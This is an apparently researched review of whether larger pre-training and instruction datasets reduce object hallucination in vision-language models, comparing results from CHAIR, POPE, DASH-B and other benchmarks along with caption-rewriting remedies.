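| Finding the right caption for a COCO image | 51.4% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Identifying where a household photograph was taken | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
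| Finding the right caption in Telugu | 3.6% | 26.9% | 34.7% |

Increasing the data from one billion to 10 billion pairs improved results on all four tests. Increasing it further to 100 billion made little difference on ImageNet and COCO but continued to improve results on the other two.

The same pattern appeared across the full set of tests. On the standard ones, the difference between 10 billion and 100 billion pairs had a p-value of 0.9, so chance alone would often produce a difference at least as large. The extra pairs may still have had some effect, since ImageNet accuracy rose slightly for all three encoder sizes. On tests of cultural diversity, which use photographs of homes, objects and landmarks from many parts of the world, the improvement was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.002.

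The household photographs come from Dollar Street, a collection of pictures from homes with different incomes around the world. The increase from 35.9% to 41.7% mentioned earlier is for the medium-sized encoder, which scored 36.4% with one billion pairs and so didn't improve between one billion and 10 billion. Individual results can differ considerably from a smooth curve.

Results for Telugu, an Indian language, show most clearly that new pairs can raise accuracy more than repeated ones. Telugu accounts for about 0.036% of the web pages in the dataset. If its share of the pairs is the same, the smallest dataset has about 360,000 Telugu pairs, and the encoder trained on each of them 100 times. With the largest dataset, it trained on about 36 million different Telugu pairs once each. The number of Telugu examples, counting repeats, was the same in both cases, but accuracy was almost ten times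 higher with the largest dataset.

These results suggest that the encoder's recognition of common objects improves little after 10 billion pairs. CHAIR on COCO counts only 80 everyday categories, so going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs probably wouldn't change the scores much. The benefit would more likely appear with objects that are common in some parts of the world but rare on the web, and COCO-based tests would miss it.

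### Did the larger datasets improve captions?

An encoder doesn't write captions, so Wang and colleagues also tested whether the gains carried over to a model that does. Following the design of PaliGemma, an existing VLM, they attached the language model to each of the medium-sized encoders trained on one billion, 10 billion and 100 billion pairs. They gave each combination generative pre-training on 50 million examples, then fine-tuned it for captioning, answering questions and other tasks. They ran the comparison twice, once with the encoder's weights fixed and once with them free to change.

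In both runs, caption scores were slightly lower with 100 billion pairs than with one billion. On COCO, they fell from 134.6 to 134.4 in one run and from 135.0 to 134.0 in the other. On NoCaps, they fell from 114.1 to 112.8 and from 113.4 to 113.3. The models trained on 10 billion pairs had the lowest scores, which Wang and colleagues treat as noise. They also found no consistent gain across the other tasks.

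One possible reason is that one billion pairs are already enough for the objects in these images. Dolphins and accordions, for example, aren't rare on the web. An object that appears in one of every million pairs would still have about 1,000 examples in the smallest dataset.

The other possible reason is that the generative stage was the same size in every run. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, only generative training on CC3M clearly reduced hallucination. If a model's ability to name objects depends mainly on generative training, training the encoder on 100 billion pairs won't help much when the generative stage uses only 50 million examples. Varying the amount of data in both stages would show which explanation is right.

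Hallucination could have changed without affecting these scores, but the result is a reason not to assume that training a VLM's encoder on more images reduces hallucination.

### Associations that did not weaken

Wang and colleagues also measured social biases. They gave the encoders random ImageNet pictures and compared how well each picture matched the labels "Male" and "Female." For the largest encoder, "Male" was the closer match for 86.8% of the pictures after training on one billion pairs, 85.0% after 10 billion and 86.6% after 100 billion.

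They then used photographs of faces to test associations between gender and occupation. For each photograph, the encoder had to choose between two labels, such as "secretary" and "manager" or "nurse" and "doctor." They compared its choices for men and women and found that bias did not decrease with more data.

This is what one would expect from random samples, which preserve the web's associations at any size.

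However, the association between gender and occupation is only an analogy for the association between objects that appear together. The test forced the encoder to choose between two labels for a person, and a face usually contains no evidence about the person's job. A photograph of a desk does show evidence of whether there is a mouse on it, and a better encoder could use that evidence even if it associated desks with mice just as strongly. The bias results make it less likely that more data alone weakens associations, but they don't measure how often a VLM invents an object.

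### Hallucination scores in newer scaling experiments

Published comparisons of CHAIR or POPE at several sizes of pre-training data are hard to find. Researchers more often report such comparisons for the much smaller datasets used in later training. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026), for example, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on preference pairs, each of which has a better and a worse answer about the same image:

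| Preference pairs | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Coverage on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 38.6% | 12.1% | 48.3% |
| 2,600 | 22.6% | 7.0% | 44.4% |
| 5,200 | 12.2% | 3.9% | 40.8% |
| 10,900 | 10.6% | 3.5% | 37.8% |

Hallucination fell sharply and then leveled off after about 5,200 preference pairs, while coverage kept falling, so some of the improvement came from mentioning fewer objects. CHAIR_s also leveled off as preference data increased in *When Prompts Override Vision*. These experiments show how quickly a few thousand examples can change a model's behavior. They provide little evidence about pre-training, though, because preference pairs directly teach a model which answers to avoid and ordinary image-text pairs don't.

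Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the right experiment in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. They trained a VLM on text and images together from the start, without an existing encoder or language model. They tested their largest model, which uses about three billion parameters at a time, after every 25 billion training tokens. In the run with the most image data, 75 billion of the 325 billion tokens came from web image-text pairs and documents that mix images with text.

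The 23 tests of image understanding included HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions about images, including charts and optical illusions. Accuracy on HallusionBench fell from 51.6% after 25 billion tokens to 43.9% after 325 billion, while the average across all 23 tests rose from 25.9% to 37.5%.

This is very weak evidence that more data made hallucination worse. Random guessing on yes/no questions gives about 50% accuracy, so the model was never clearly better than chance. Almost the entire drop happened between the first two measurements, and accuracy then moved between 41% and 49% without a clear trend.

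The score also depended on how many sample questions came before the real one. The fully trained model scored 47.8% with none, 49.2% with one and 43.9% with three. The smallest model, which uses only 71 million parameters at a time, scored 52.3% with no sample questions, higher than the largest. A test that ranks the models this way isn't measuring how well they use images. On MME, another set of yes/no questions, the largest model's accuracy rose from 51.4% to 59.9% over the same training run.

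Unlike POPE, HallusionBench includes questions about optical illusions and charts, where a wrong answer doesn't necessarily involve an invented object. Even a clear trend would therefore have been only indirect evidence about object hallucination.

*SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) shows the scores of a two-billion-parameter model rising steadily as pre-training increased to 360 billion tokens, both on an overall average and on questions about photographs and about text in images. The rise is encouraging, but average scores can't replace a specific measurement. In Wu and colleagues' results, an average improved by more than 11 points while a particular score fell.

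Newer models aren't always trained on more data. *Caption First, VQA Second* (2026) reports that Qwen2-VL was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5-VL on 4.1 trillion, but the newer Qwen3-VL on only about 2.2 trillion. The paper notes that changes in the data mix and training method can allow newer models to match or beat older ones with less data. If one of these models hallucinates less than its predecessor, the number of tokens alone can't explain why.

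## Do models of 2025 and 2026 still invent objects?

Recent models still invent objects, although they do so less often than older ones on ordinary photographs. Qwen3-VL, from 2025, mentions an absent object in about a quarter of its detailed captions of COCO images, while LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, does so in about half. Error rates are much higher on images chosen because they mislead models.

Comparing finished models can show whether those trained on far more data than the captioning models of 2022 still invent objects, but it can't isolate the effect of data.

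Error rates on specially chosen images, such as those in DASH-B, can be far higher than on ordinary ones. Suppose a model wrongly reports a bathtub in one of every 10,000 web images. A search through a billion images would turn up 100,000 errors. The model would have a TNR of zero on a benchmark made only of those images, even though its TNR on ordinary images was 99.99%. The chosen images are useful for finding which kinds of mistakes remain.

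### Captions of ordinary photographs

*HaloProbe* gives CHAIR scores for five open models with about seven or eight billion parameters. Each model described 500 random COCO images in detail, always picking the most likely next token:

| Model | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra | 53.0% | 15.9% | 72.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6% | 15.2% | 75.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.6% | 9.8% | 69.4 |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.6% | 8.7% | 74.5 |
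| Qwen3-VL | 24.8% | 8.0% | 74.6 |

These scores imply that for every 100 objects in the images, LLaVA-1.5 named about 67 correctly and invented about 12, while Qwen3-VL named about 63 correctly and invented about 5. Cutting captions short usually removes more correct objects than wrong ones, so most of Qwen3-VL's improvement is probably real.

MiniGPT-4 is also from 2023, but its CHAIR_i is not much higher than Qwen3-VL's. This is partly because its captions mention fewer objects, with an estimated coverage of only about 56%.

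Inventing objects in a quarter of captions is still a lot for familiar photographs of everyday objects. Many of these errors can be detected. When a separate program flagged likely errors in Qwen3-VL's captions and GPT-5 deleted them, CHAIR_s fell to 12.2% and F1 stayed the same.

### Conversations about ordinary photographs

People often ask a model several questions about an image instead of requesting one caption. Li and colleagues imitate this in a test called CEDI, in which GPT-4o plays a user with a goal, such as a visually impaired person looking for a restroom. Some questions are straightforward, while others ask about a plausible but absent object or assume one is present, as in "What is the man using to eat the cake?" when the image shows no man.

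A program turns the model's answers into a network of objects, attributes and relations, and compares it with the image's annotations. The score is a weighted sum of the edits needed to make the two match, so lower is better. On 200 COCO images, GPT-5.4 mini scored 80.6, compared with 60.5 for the older GPT-4o and 91.1 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The three models ranked in the same order on 300 images from two other sources.

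This doesn't show that GPT-5.4 mini invents more objects than GPT-4o, because the score also counts missing objects, wrong colors and wrong positions. A true detail that the annotators left out counts as an error too. GPT-5.4 mini's coverage on COCO was slightly higher than GPT-4o's, at 37.0% against 34.6%. When people checked answers from four other models, 62% of the errors they found were invented objects.

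Models seem to make more errors in conversation than in brief captions, even without misleading questions. On Visual Genome images, three open models had an average CHAIR_i of 29.1% for brief captions, 48.6% in CEDI's conversations, and 45.2% in those conversations without the misleading questions. Coverage roughly doubled, so much of the increase probably comes from the models saying more. These scores depend on Visual Genome's annotations and aren't comparable with the COCO scores above.

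### How DASH searches for errors

DASH, the method that Augustin and colleagues used to build DASH-B, searches the web collection ReLAION-5B without human labeling. Its test question is "Can you see a [object] in this image?" The search works like this:

1. For each object, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that often go with the object but don't include it. For a cello, one describes a page of sheet music.
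2. The program retrieves the 20 images that best match each description, or 1,000 per object.
3. An object detector discards every image that it gives more than a 10% chance of containing the object. The program keeps the remaining images only if the VLM answers "yes."
4. For each image it keeps, the program retrieves 50 similar ones, removes near-duplicates and filters them in the same way.
5. It merges groups of similar images into clusters. A cluster shows that the VLM makes the same mistake repeatedly.

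The descriptions in the first step reflect what a language model expects to be confusing. To find less obvious errors, a second version called DASH-OPT searches with generated images instead. It starts from the same descriptions and adjusts an image generator's inputs over 25 steps to minimize this loss:

loss = − log P(VLM answers "yes") − log(1 − P(detector finds the object))

The first term rewards images that mislead the VLM. The second stops the generator from simply drawing the object.

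One search for leopards began with a description of cracks in a rock. PaliGemma, the VLM being tested, initially gave a 4% probability to "yes" when asked whether the picture showed a leopard. By the last step, the picture showed beads and the probability had risen to 79%. The search then found a cluster of 276 real photographs in which PaliGemma reported a leopard. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the association may come from beads with a leopard pattern, which are sold as "leopard beads."

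### What the search found

Augustin and colleagues ran both versions on three VLMs and 380 types of object, including all 80 from COCO:

| Model | Images found with text | Images found with DASH-OPT | Clusters found with text | Clusters found with DASH-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 99,300 | 221,700 | 1,892 | 3,895 |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna | 162,400 | 252,000 | 3,632 | 4,632 |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral | 78,500 | 133,800 | 2,001 | 3,229 |

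That makes about 950,000 images and 19,000 clusters, although different searches may have found some of the same images.

Some errors follow ordinary co-occurrence, such as reporting a cello in pictures of sheet music. Others seem to come from words with more than one meaning. PaliGemma reported a ptarmigan, a kind of bird, in thousands of pictures, many of them mountain landscapes. Several mountains are called Ptarmigan Peak, so the model may have learned from web captions to connect the word with mountains in general. If so, training on more captions from the same source could reinforce the mistake instead of correcting it.

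Smaller image collections can miss such errors. PaliGemma mistook colorful rubber boots for an apple and baobab trees for a sausage. The most similar images in COCO and Objects365 didn't cause the same errors, even though Objects365 has 1.7 million images.

The automatic filter was fairly accurate. People checked ten of PaliGemma's images for each of the 380 objects and found that 5.2% did contain the object, 7.8% were ambiguous, and the other 87% were clear errors.

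The wording of the question mattered much more for PaliGemma than for the other two models. Across 11 wordings, LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna answered "yes" to an average of 82% of the images found for it, and the version with Mistral to 79%. PaliGemma's average was 72%, but it answered "yes" only 31% of the time to "Is [object] in the image?", a question included in its training. That training had reduced errors for this wording and similar ones, but not for most others.

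### Do the same images mislead other models?

Augustin and colleagues then showed the images to six VLMs that had played no part in the search. They also measured how often each model recognized objects that were present, using images from COCO, Objects365 and ImageNet:

| Model | Wrong "yes" answers on DASH images | Present objects recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Prismatic with CLIP | 60% | 83% |
| Prismatic with SigLIP | 43% | 77% |
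| LLaVA-NeXT with Llama 3 | 31% | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19% | 85% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 18% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2-VL-11B | 11% | 80% |

The two Prismatic models share a language model but have different vision encoders. The SigLIP version made fewer errors but also recognized fewer objects, so part of its advantage may come from answering "no" more often.

The language model also affects hallucination. The three LLaVA-NeXT versions share an encoder and a training procedure but use different language models. On the images that DASH-OPT found for PaliGemma, the version with Vicuna wrongly answered "yes" 43% of the time, compared with 23% for the version with Mistral and 22% for the one with Llama 3.

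Qwen2-VL made far fewer errors than the Prismatic models without recognizing fewer of the objects present. This is a real improvement on these images, but Qwen2-VL also differs from the Prismatic models in its encoder, language model and training data. Making its language model about ten times larger hardly changed the result.

### From POPE to DASH-B

DASH-B has 1,341 images that misled both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B, the two largely resistant models. The images cover 70 types of object, and two people confirmed that the object was absent from each one. The benchmark also includes another 1,341 photographs in which the object is present.

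| Model | TNR on POPE | TNR on DASH-B | Present objects recognized on DASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 97.3% | 40.9% | 96.8% |
| Ovis2-8B | 94.9% | 44.8% | 98.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 95.8% | 60.2% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.7% | 77.0% | 95.7% |

GPT-4o mini's POPE score is less certain because it gave a valid answer for only 77.5% of the images.

All four models recognized at least 90% of the objects that were present, so they can generally identify these objects in a clear photograph. Their weakness is saying "yes" when the object is absent. A model can score well on POPE and still have this weakness. PaliGemma 2 3B had the highest true negative rate on POPE but the lowest on DASH-B.

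Larger models didn't consistently do better. InternVL2.5's true negative rate on DASH-B was 47% with 8 billion parameters, 57% with 26 billion, 55% with 38 billion and 50% with 78 billion. In February 2026, Augustin and colleagues' leaderboard listed 18 models, none released that year, with GPT-4o mini in first place.

### Are rare objects more prone to errors?

If more data helps mainly by teaching models rarer objects, the remaining errors should concentrate among rare objects. Augustin and colleagues tested this with four groups of 25 objects from Open Images, ranging from most to least common. Some objects in the rarest group have no labeled examples in the dataset.

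In all three VLMs, DASH found more errors for objects that are rarer in Open Images. For PaliGemma, it found an average of 506 images that triggered errors per object in the rarest group, and far fewer for common objects, which have tens of thousands of labeled examples. PaliGemma had trained on questions about Open Images, so the labels are a reasonable guide to part of its training data. The two LLaVA-NeXT models hadn't, but they showed the same trend. Augustin and colleagues suggest that objects rare in Open Images may also be rare in the web data used to train CLIP.

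This is some of the best evidence that exposure to an object matters, but it doesn't prove that adding examples would remove the errors, because rare objects also tend to have more obscure names and to resemble other things more closely. The search could also exaggerate the trend. Pictures of a typical setting for a common object often contain the object, so the detector discards more of them. With only 25 objects per group, a few words like "ptarmigan" can strongly affect the average.

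Common objects weren't immune either. DASH found clusters for strawberries, beds, buses and dining tables.

### Training on the errors

Augustin and colleagues also used the images to fine-tune PaliGemma. For each object, they sampled 200 images that had caused a wrong "yes" and 400 that contained the object. They kept DASH-B's images out of the training set.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TNR on DASH-B | 26.4% | 45.9% |
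| Present objects recognized on DASH-B | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy on AMBER's object questions | 93.2% | 95.4% |
| Accuracy on POPE | 87.2% | 86.4% |
| Average CIDEr on two captioning tests | 101.0 | 99.2 |

PaliGemma rejected about a quarter of the absent objects before this training and nearly half after it. On clusters held out from training, its true negative rate rose from zero to 57.6%, so the benefit extended to new kinds of images, though the model still failed on more than 40% of them. Its scores on POPE and captioning fell slightly, which suggests that this training would work better mixed with other tasks.

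The results depended heavily on the choice of positive examples. In an earlier run, most positive examples showed the object prominently. The TNR on the held-out clusters reached 77.7%, but the model recognized only 56.6% of the objects present in Objects365 images, down from 69.0%. Many objects in that dataset are small, and the model had started missing them. Replacing some of the positive examples with Objects365 training images raised recognition to 73.0%, but the model also gave more wrong "yes" answers.

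### Questions about several images

Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, tested 29 models on 3,484 questions about sets of images. The questions about object existence include "Is there at least one dog in any of these images?" and "In which image does a dog appear?" This table shows accuracy on the existence questions under three difficult conditions:

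| Model | Misleading scenes | Small or hidden objects | Many images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 78.4% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.5% | 80.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.0% | 73.6% | 28.0% |
| Average of all 29 models | 51.9% | 51.5% | 30.0% |

The misleading scenes are the most relevant to object hallucination. Like POPE's adversarial questions, they test whether a model reports an object that is absent from its usual surroundings, such as a frying pan in a kitchen. GPT-5 answered about 11% of the questions about these scenes incorrectly. When objects are small or hidden, a wrong answer often means the model missed something, and when there are many images, it may mean the model picked the wrong image.

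Min and colleagues also asked some models about each image separately and combined the answers. This consistently gave better results than asking about all the images together, so some of the errors come from having to track several images at once. A standard image-text pair has only one image, so training on more pairs may do little to reduce these errors.

### Stress tests of GPT-5 and Gemini 3

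Fuzzing is a way of testing software by altering its inputs until it fails. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied it to VLMs. They started from 2,170 pairs of images and questions, about 200 of which test whether a model reports absent objects. Before any fuzzing, the error rates on those 200 were:

| Model | Object existence errors |
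|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.0% |
| GPT-5 | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0% |

With 200 questions, each rate has a standard error of two to three percentage points, so the differences between versions of GPT-5 or Gemini could easily be due to chance. The automatic scoring also agreed with human judgments on only 74% of answers across the whole benchmark. Zhou and colleagues argue that newer models with stronger reasoning can be less faithful to the image. GPT-5.2's overall error rate is slightly higher than its predecessors', but the object existence scores did not get worse.

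These rates also do not describe ordinary photographs. The questions come from existing benchmarks, some of which use edited or distorted images, and the annotators edited some images further to make them harder.

The fuzzing program then added distractions, such as irrelevant text, false appeals to experts, stickers and changes of visual style. GPT-5.2's overall error rate rose from 28.2% to 34.2%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 29.8% to 36.5%. These rates also count invented facts and failures to reject impossible questions, so they don't show how much object hallucination increased. Zhou and colleagues describe object errors as relatively well handled, but in one of their examples, Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered that an image had no car, then reported one after the program changed the image's style and added misleading text.

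Hallucination research often tests older models. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (November 2026) still used LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2.5-VL and Shikra. HaloProbe, CEDI, DASH-B and the multi-image and fuzzing benchmarks give no results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so they can't show whether those models invent fewer objects.

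## Does the kind of data matter more than the amount?

The content of training captions can matter more than their number. In a 2025 pre-training experiment, rewriting the captions of the same images raised the share of hallucination-free descriptions after fine-tuning from 39% to 72%. Using five times as many of the rewritten pairs made no measurable difference. Dai and colleagues' comparison of Visual Genome with CC3M, which has far more images, also supports this. Most other experiments on caption content concern instruction tuning, where changing the data can also change how much a model writes.

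### Does more instruction data increase hallucination?

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *HallE-Control*, concluded that it does. They compared versions of LLaVA-7B after instruction tuning on 80,000, 158,000 and 2.4 million examples, all of which GPT-4 had written. Each model described 100 Visual Genome images in detail. GPT-4 then extracted the objects from each description and compared them with the image's annotations. They also tested the models on POPE:

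| | 80,000 examples | 158,000 examples | 2.4 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_s | 72% | 82% | 87% |
| CHAIR_i | 19.7% | 25.3% | 23.3% |
| Coverage | 32.7% | 33.6% | 47.5% |
| Words per caption | 92 | 110 | 297 |
| Objects per caption | 9.2 | 9.3 | 18.1 |
| Accuracy on POPE's popular set | 59.9% | 65.1% | 50.8% |
| TNR on POPE's popular set | 26% | 37% | 11% |

The TNR figures are calculated from the published accuracy and recall. The paper's table appears to have the two CHAIR labels swapped. It lists 72, 82 and 87 as CHAIR_i, but the paper's other tables list 72 and 82 as CHAIR_s for the same models.

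Going from 80,000 to 158,000 examples made the descriptions worse but improved accuracy on all three POPE question sets. The number of objects per caption hardly changed, so longer lists of objects can't explain why CHAIR_i rose from 19.7% to 25.3%. With only 100 images, the ten-point rise in CHAIR_s could be chance, but the rise in CHAIR_i is less likely to be, because it is based on about 900 objects per model.

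Going from 158,000 to 2.4 million examples, by contrast, made the captions almost three times as long. The average caption went from about 7.0 correct and 2.4 invented objects to 13.9 correct and 4.2 invented, so a slightly smaller share of the objects was wrong. CHAIR_s still rose, because a longer caption has more chances to contain an error.

The POPE results are a clearer sign of harm. The model with 2.4 million examples answered "yes" to 97% of the random questions and about 90% of the others, so its accuracy was close to chance. But the largest dataset, SVIT, came from a different project, so its content may have caused these results rather than its size. Tuning the model on random samples of SVIT would have separated the effects of content and size.

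The claim that more instruction data increases hallucination is therefore too broad. Hallucination increased only in the descriptions at the first step and only in the POPE answers at the second.

### Captions that name objects the model can't see

Zhai and colleagues looked for the cause of hallucination in the training captions. GPT-4 wrote these from COCO's object labels, with instructions to include the listed objects. It didn't invent any, but some of the labeled objects were so small, blurred or hidden that even people had trouble finding them. If the vision encoder can't detect an object either, the model can only predict its name from the other words in the caption.

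Suppose the encoder produces the same output for 100 training images, each showing a keyboard on a cluttered desk. In 60 of them, a mouse is hidden in the clutter, and the caption mentions it. The model can't distinguish these images from the other 40, so its best estimate is a 60% probability of "mouse" for every image. If it names every object with a probability above 50%, it will mention a mouse in all 100 images and be wrong in 40.

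Those captions are all accurate, so a check for false statements wouldn't remove them, and adding more like them wouldn't help. An encoder that can detect the mouse would help, as would captions that don't mention it.

#### Sharper images

To test the first remedy, Zhai and colleagues varied the image resolution in a version of LLaVA with a 13-billion-parameter language model:

| Image width | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Coverage | Objects per caption |
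|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 79% | 21.7% | 32.0% | 9.1 |
| 224 pixels | 74% | 19.3% | 32.8% | 9.2 |
| 336 pixels | 64% | 16.0% | 33.4% | 8.9 |

For the 112-pixel test, each image was shrunk and then enlarged to 224 pixels, which removed detail but allowed the same encoder to be used. The 336-pixel model probably used a separate version of CLIP, so resolution may not be the only difference.

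Hallucination fell while coverage and the number of objects stayed about the same, so the models given sharper images didn't improve by describing less. This agrees with Dai and colleagues' finding that encoders with smaller patches led to fewer invented objects. The result also supports the idea that poor visual evidence causes hallucination, but sharper images would help whether or not the training captions had taught the model to guess.

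The paper also reports a resolution test with LLaVA-7B, but every figure in the first row of results is identical to the 13-billion-parameter model's result at 112 pixels. This is probably a copying error, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Enlarging the language model helped less consistently. LLaVA's CHAIR_s was 82% with both 7 billion and 33 billion parameters, although its CHAIR_i fell from 25.3% to 21.8%.

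#### Marking the guesses

In another experiment, Zhai and colleagues tested the training captions more directly. They used RAM, an image-recognition model, to sort the objects in LLaVA's training captions into those RAM could detect and those it missed. They then put brackets around the missed objects and fine-tuned LLaVA-7B on the edited captions.

The model learned to bracket some of the objects in its own captions. Of the bracketed objects, 64% were wrong, compared with 17% of the unbracketed ones and 25% of all objects in the original model's captions. The model therefore had some information about which objects were likely to be wrong, even though ordinary training hadn't taught it to mark them.

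The paper's summary reports a 44% reduction in hallucination, measured with a modified version of CHAIR across all objects, bracketed and unbracketed. Without the bracketed objects, the reduction is about a third.

They also built a control for how much the model guesses. It is a single added layer W, trained on 33,000 captions while the rest of the model stayed fixed:

adjusted output = e + εWe

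Here e is the model's internal output just before it chooses a word, and ε is a setting between −1 and 1. The model was trained with ε = −1 on captions that named only detected objects and ε = 1 on captions that also named undetected ones. After training, users can choose ε.

In LLaVA-7B, changing ε from 1 to −1 lowered CHAIR_i from 26.6% to 20.9% and raised coverage by about one point. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the same change lowered CHAIR_i from 14.6% to 6.4% and coverage from 36.1% to 34.4%. The images and the encoder were the same at both settings, so the model could avoid many guesses without any improvement in its visual perception.

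#### Removing what a particular model can't see

RAM may miss objects that LLaVA's encoder can detect, and the reverse. Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, adapted captions to each model instead. Their method, KnowAda, prepares data for fine-tuning as follows:

1. A language model turns the details in a caption into questions, such as "How many limousines are parked underneath the track?"
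2. The VLM answers each question several times.
3. Another program compares the answers with the original caption. If more than a chosen share is wrong, it treats the detail as unknown to that VLM.
4. A language model removes the unknown details or makes them vaguer. For example, "three limousines" becomes "vehicles."

In the main experiment, the limit for wrong answers was 20%. The researchers fine-tuned three VLMs on either the original or the adapted captions from DOCCI, a dataset of detailed descriptions written by people. Human judges then checked the statements in each model's own captions:

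| Model | Training captions | Wrong statements | Reference details covered | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | Original | 33.4% | 48.1% | 109 |
| LLaVA-7B | Adapted | 17.1% | 31.8% | 55 |
| TinyLLaVA | Original | 51.8% | 31.4% | 100 |
| TinyLLaVA | Adapted | 34.5% | 22.5% | 53 |
| PaliGemma | Original | 20.4% | 43.2% | 62 |
| PaliGemma | Adapted | 18.3% | 38.9% | 65 |

The share of wrong statements fell in all three models, but it fell much more in the two whose captions became about half as long. PaliGemma's captions stayed about the same length, and its error rate fell by only two points. The judges checked just 20 images per model, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

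Shorter captions probably don't fully explain the improvement. Yanuka and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA-7B on captions they had shortened by cutting sentences, and on captions that the language model Gemini had simplified without testing LLaVA. KnowAda gave a better balance between accuracy and detail than either. This supports the idea that it matters which details the training captions include. But the statements also cover details such as colors and numbers, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from naming fewer absent objects.

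### Training on questions about absent objects

Ordinary captions rarely mention what is absent from an image. A model trained only on such captions gets little practice answering "no," which may be why so many early VLMs almost always answered "yes."

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, added this practice during instruction tuning. They had GPT-4 write 400,000 instructions with answers, including misleading instructions about absent objects, real objects with the wrong attributes, and false facts. For the first two kinds, GPT-4 worked from Visual Genome's descriptions and object locations and didn't see the image.

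After mPLUG-Owl was tuned on this dataset, its accuracy on the MME benchmark rose from 55% to 78% on negative questions and from 62% to 69% on positive ones. A model that had only learned to say "no" more often would have done worse on the positive questions, so this is good evidence of a real improvement. MiniGPT-4 also improved, from 54% to 68% on negative questions and from 53% to 58% on positive ones.

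Ten experts checked 500 examples and found 85% of the answers acceptable, so the data wasn't especially clean. Liu and colleagues also found that a balanced mix of positive and negative examples made the model more robust, which suggests that the dataset's composition mattered, not only its size.

Training on an image doesn't stop a model from hallucinating objects in it. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) introduced POPEv2, a benchmark of images from the models' own training data with certain objects masked. Models hallucinated more often on images they had seen during training than on unseen ones. They may have partly learned which objects go with a particular image instead of checking whether those objects are visible. If so, training repeatedly on the same image-text pairs could make the problem worse.

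The same paper describes a way to unlearn this bias by reusing the training data, without new images, and updating about 2% of a model's parameters. The method reduced hallucination both in answers to questions and in free descriptions, in models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters.

### Rewriting captions

Developers can also rewrite the captions of existing images. *Mitigating Fine-Grained Hallucination by Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models with Caption Rewrites* (2023) describes fine-tuning existing VLMs, such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, on five rewritten versions of each original caption. It reports that a small number of rewritten image-caption pairs can significantly reduce fine-grained object hallucination, and that the fine-tuning takes negligible computation compared with the models' original training.

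#### Recaptioned pre-training data

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, tested rewritten captions at a much larger scale and in pre-training. The team, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, first built a captioning model:

1. GPT-4o wrote detailed captions, using each image's alt-text as a source of names and facts. People reviewed the captions and kept 43,408 of them.
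2. The team fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on these captions.
3. The resulting model wrote eight captions for each of many more images. A separate program picked the best and the worst of each eight, and the team trained the model to prefer the best. They balanced the lengths so that the model wouldn't just learn to write less.
4. They repeated the last step with new captions from the improved model.

On a held-out set of images, the share of captions without any hallucinated detail rose from 48.3% for the original Qwen2-VL-7B to 77.9% for the improved model. The team then used the improved model to caption 100 million images, creating the Hunyuan-Recap100M dataset.

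To test the data, they pre-trained a VLM with the same SigLIP encoder and the same seven-billion-parameter language model on different sets of captions. Each VLM then described 1,000 images, and GPT-4o checked the details. This table shows the share of descriptions without hallucinations, before and after the same light fine-tuning:

| Pre-training captions | Pairs | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
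|---|---|---|---|
| Original alt-text | 20 million | 68.4% | 39.3% |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 20 million | 33.8% | 43.6% |
| Written by the original Qwen2-VL-7B | 20 million | 65.1% | 66.2% |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M, sample | 20 million | 73.9% | 71.9% |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M, all | 100 million | 72.6% | 70.7% |

Increasing the number of pairs from 20 million to 100 million made no clear difference to hallucination. The gap was about one point, which could easily be due to chance with 1,000 test images. The extra pairs did improve the model's recognition, raising its average score from 43.8% to 53.7% on a separate test of 1,197 images from 20 domains, such as animals, landmarks and food. This didn't reduce hallucinated descriptions, possibly because the model also learned to mention more specific things.

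The kind of caption made a large difference. The alt-text and Hunyuan-Recap100M models trained on the same images, but their scores were 33 points apart after fine-tuning. The alt-text model may have scored better before fine-tuning because it wrote short descriptions, since alt-text contains little detail. Fine-tuning probably taught it to write more than its pre-training had prepared it for.

Errors in the training captions also seem to carry over to the model. In samples of 1,000 captions, 29.7% from Recap-DataComp-1B were free of hallucinations, and the model trained on that dataset reached 33.8%. For Hunyuan-Recap100M, the figures were 77.9% and 73.9%. The two datasets cover different images, so the captions may not explain all of the gap between the models.

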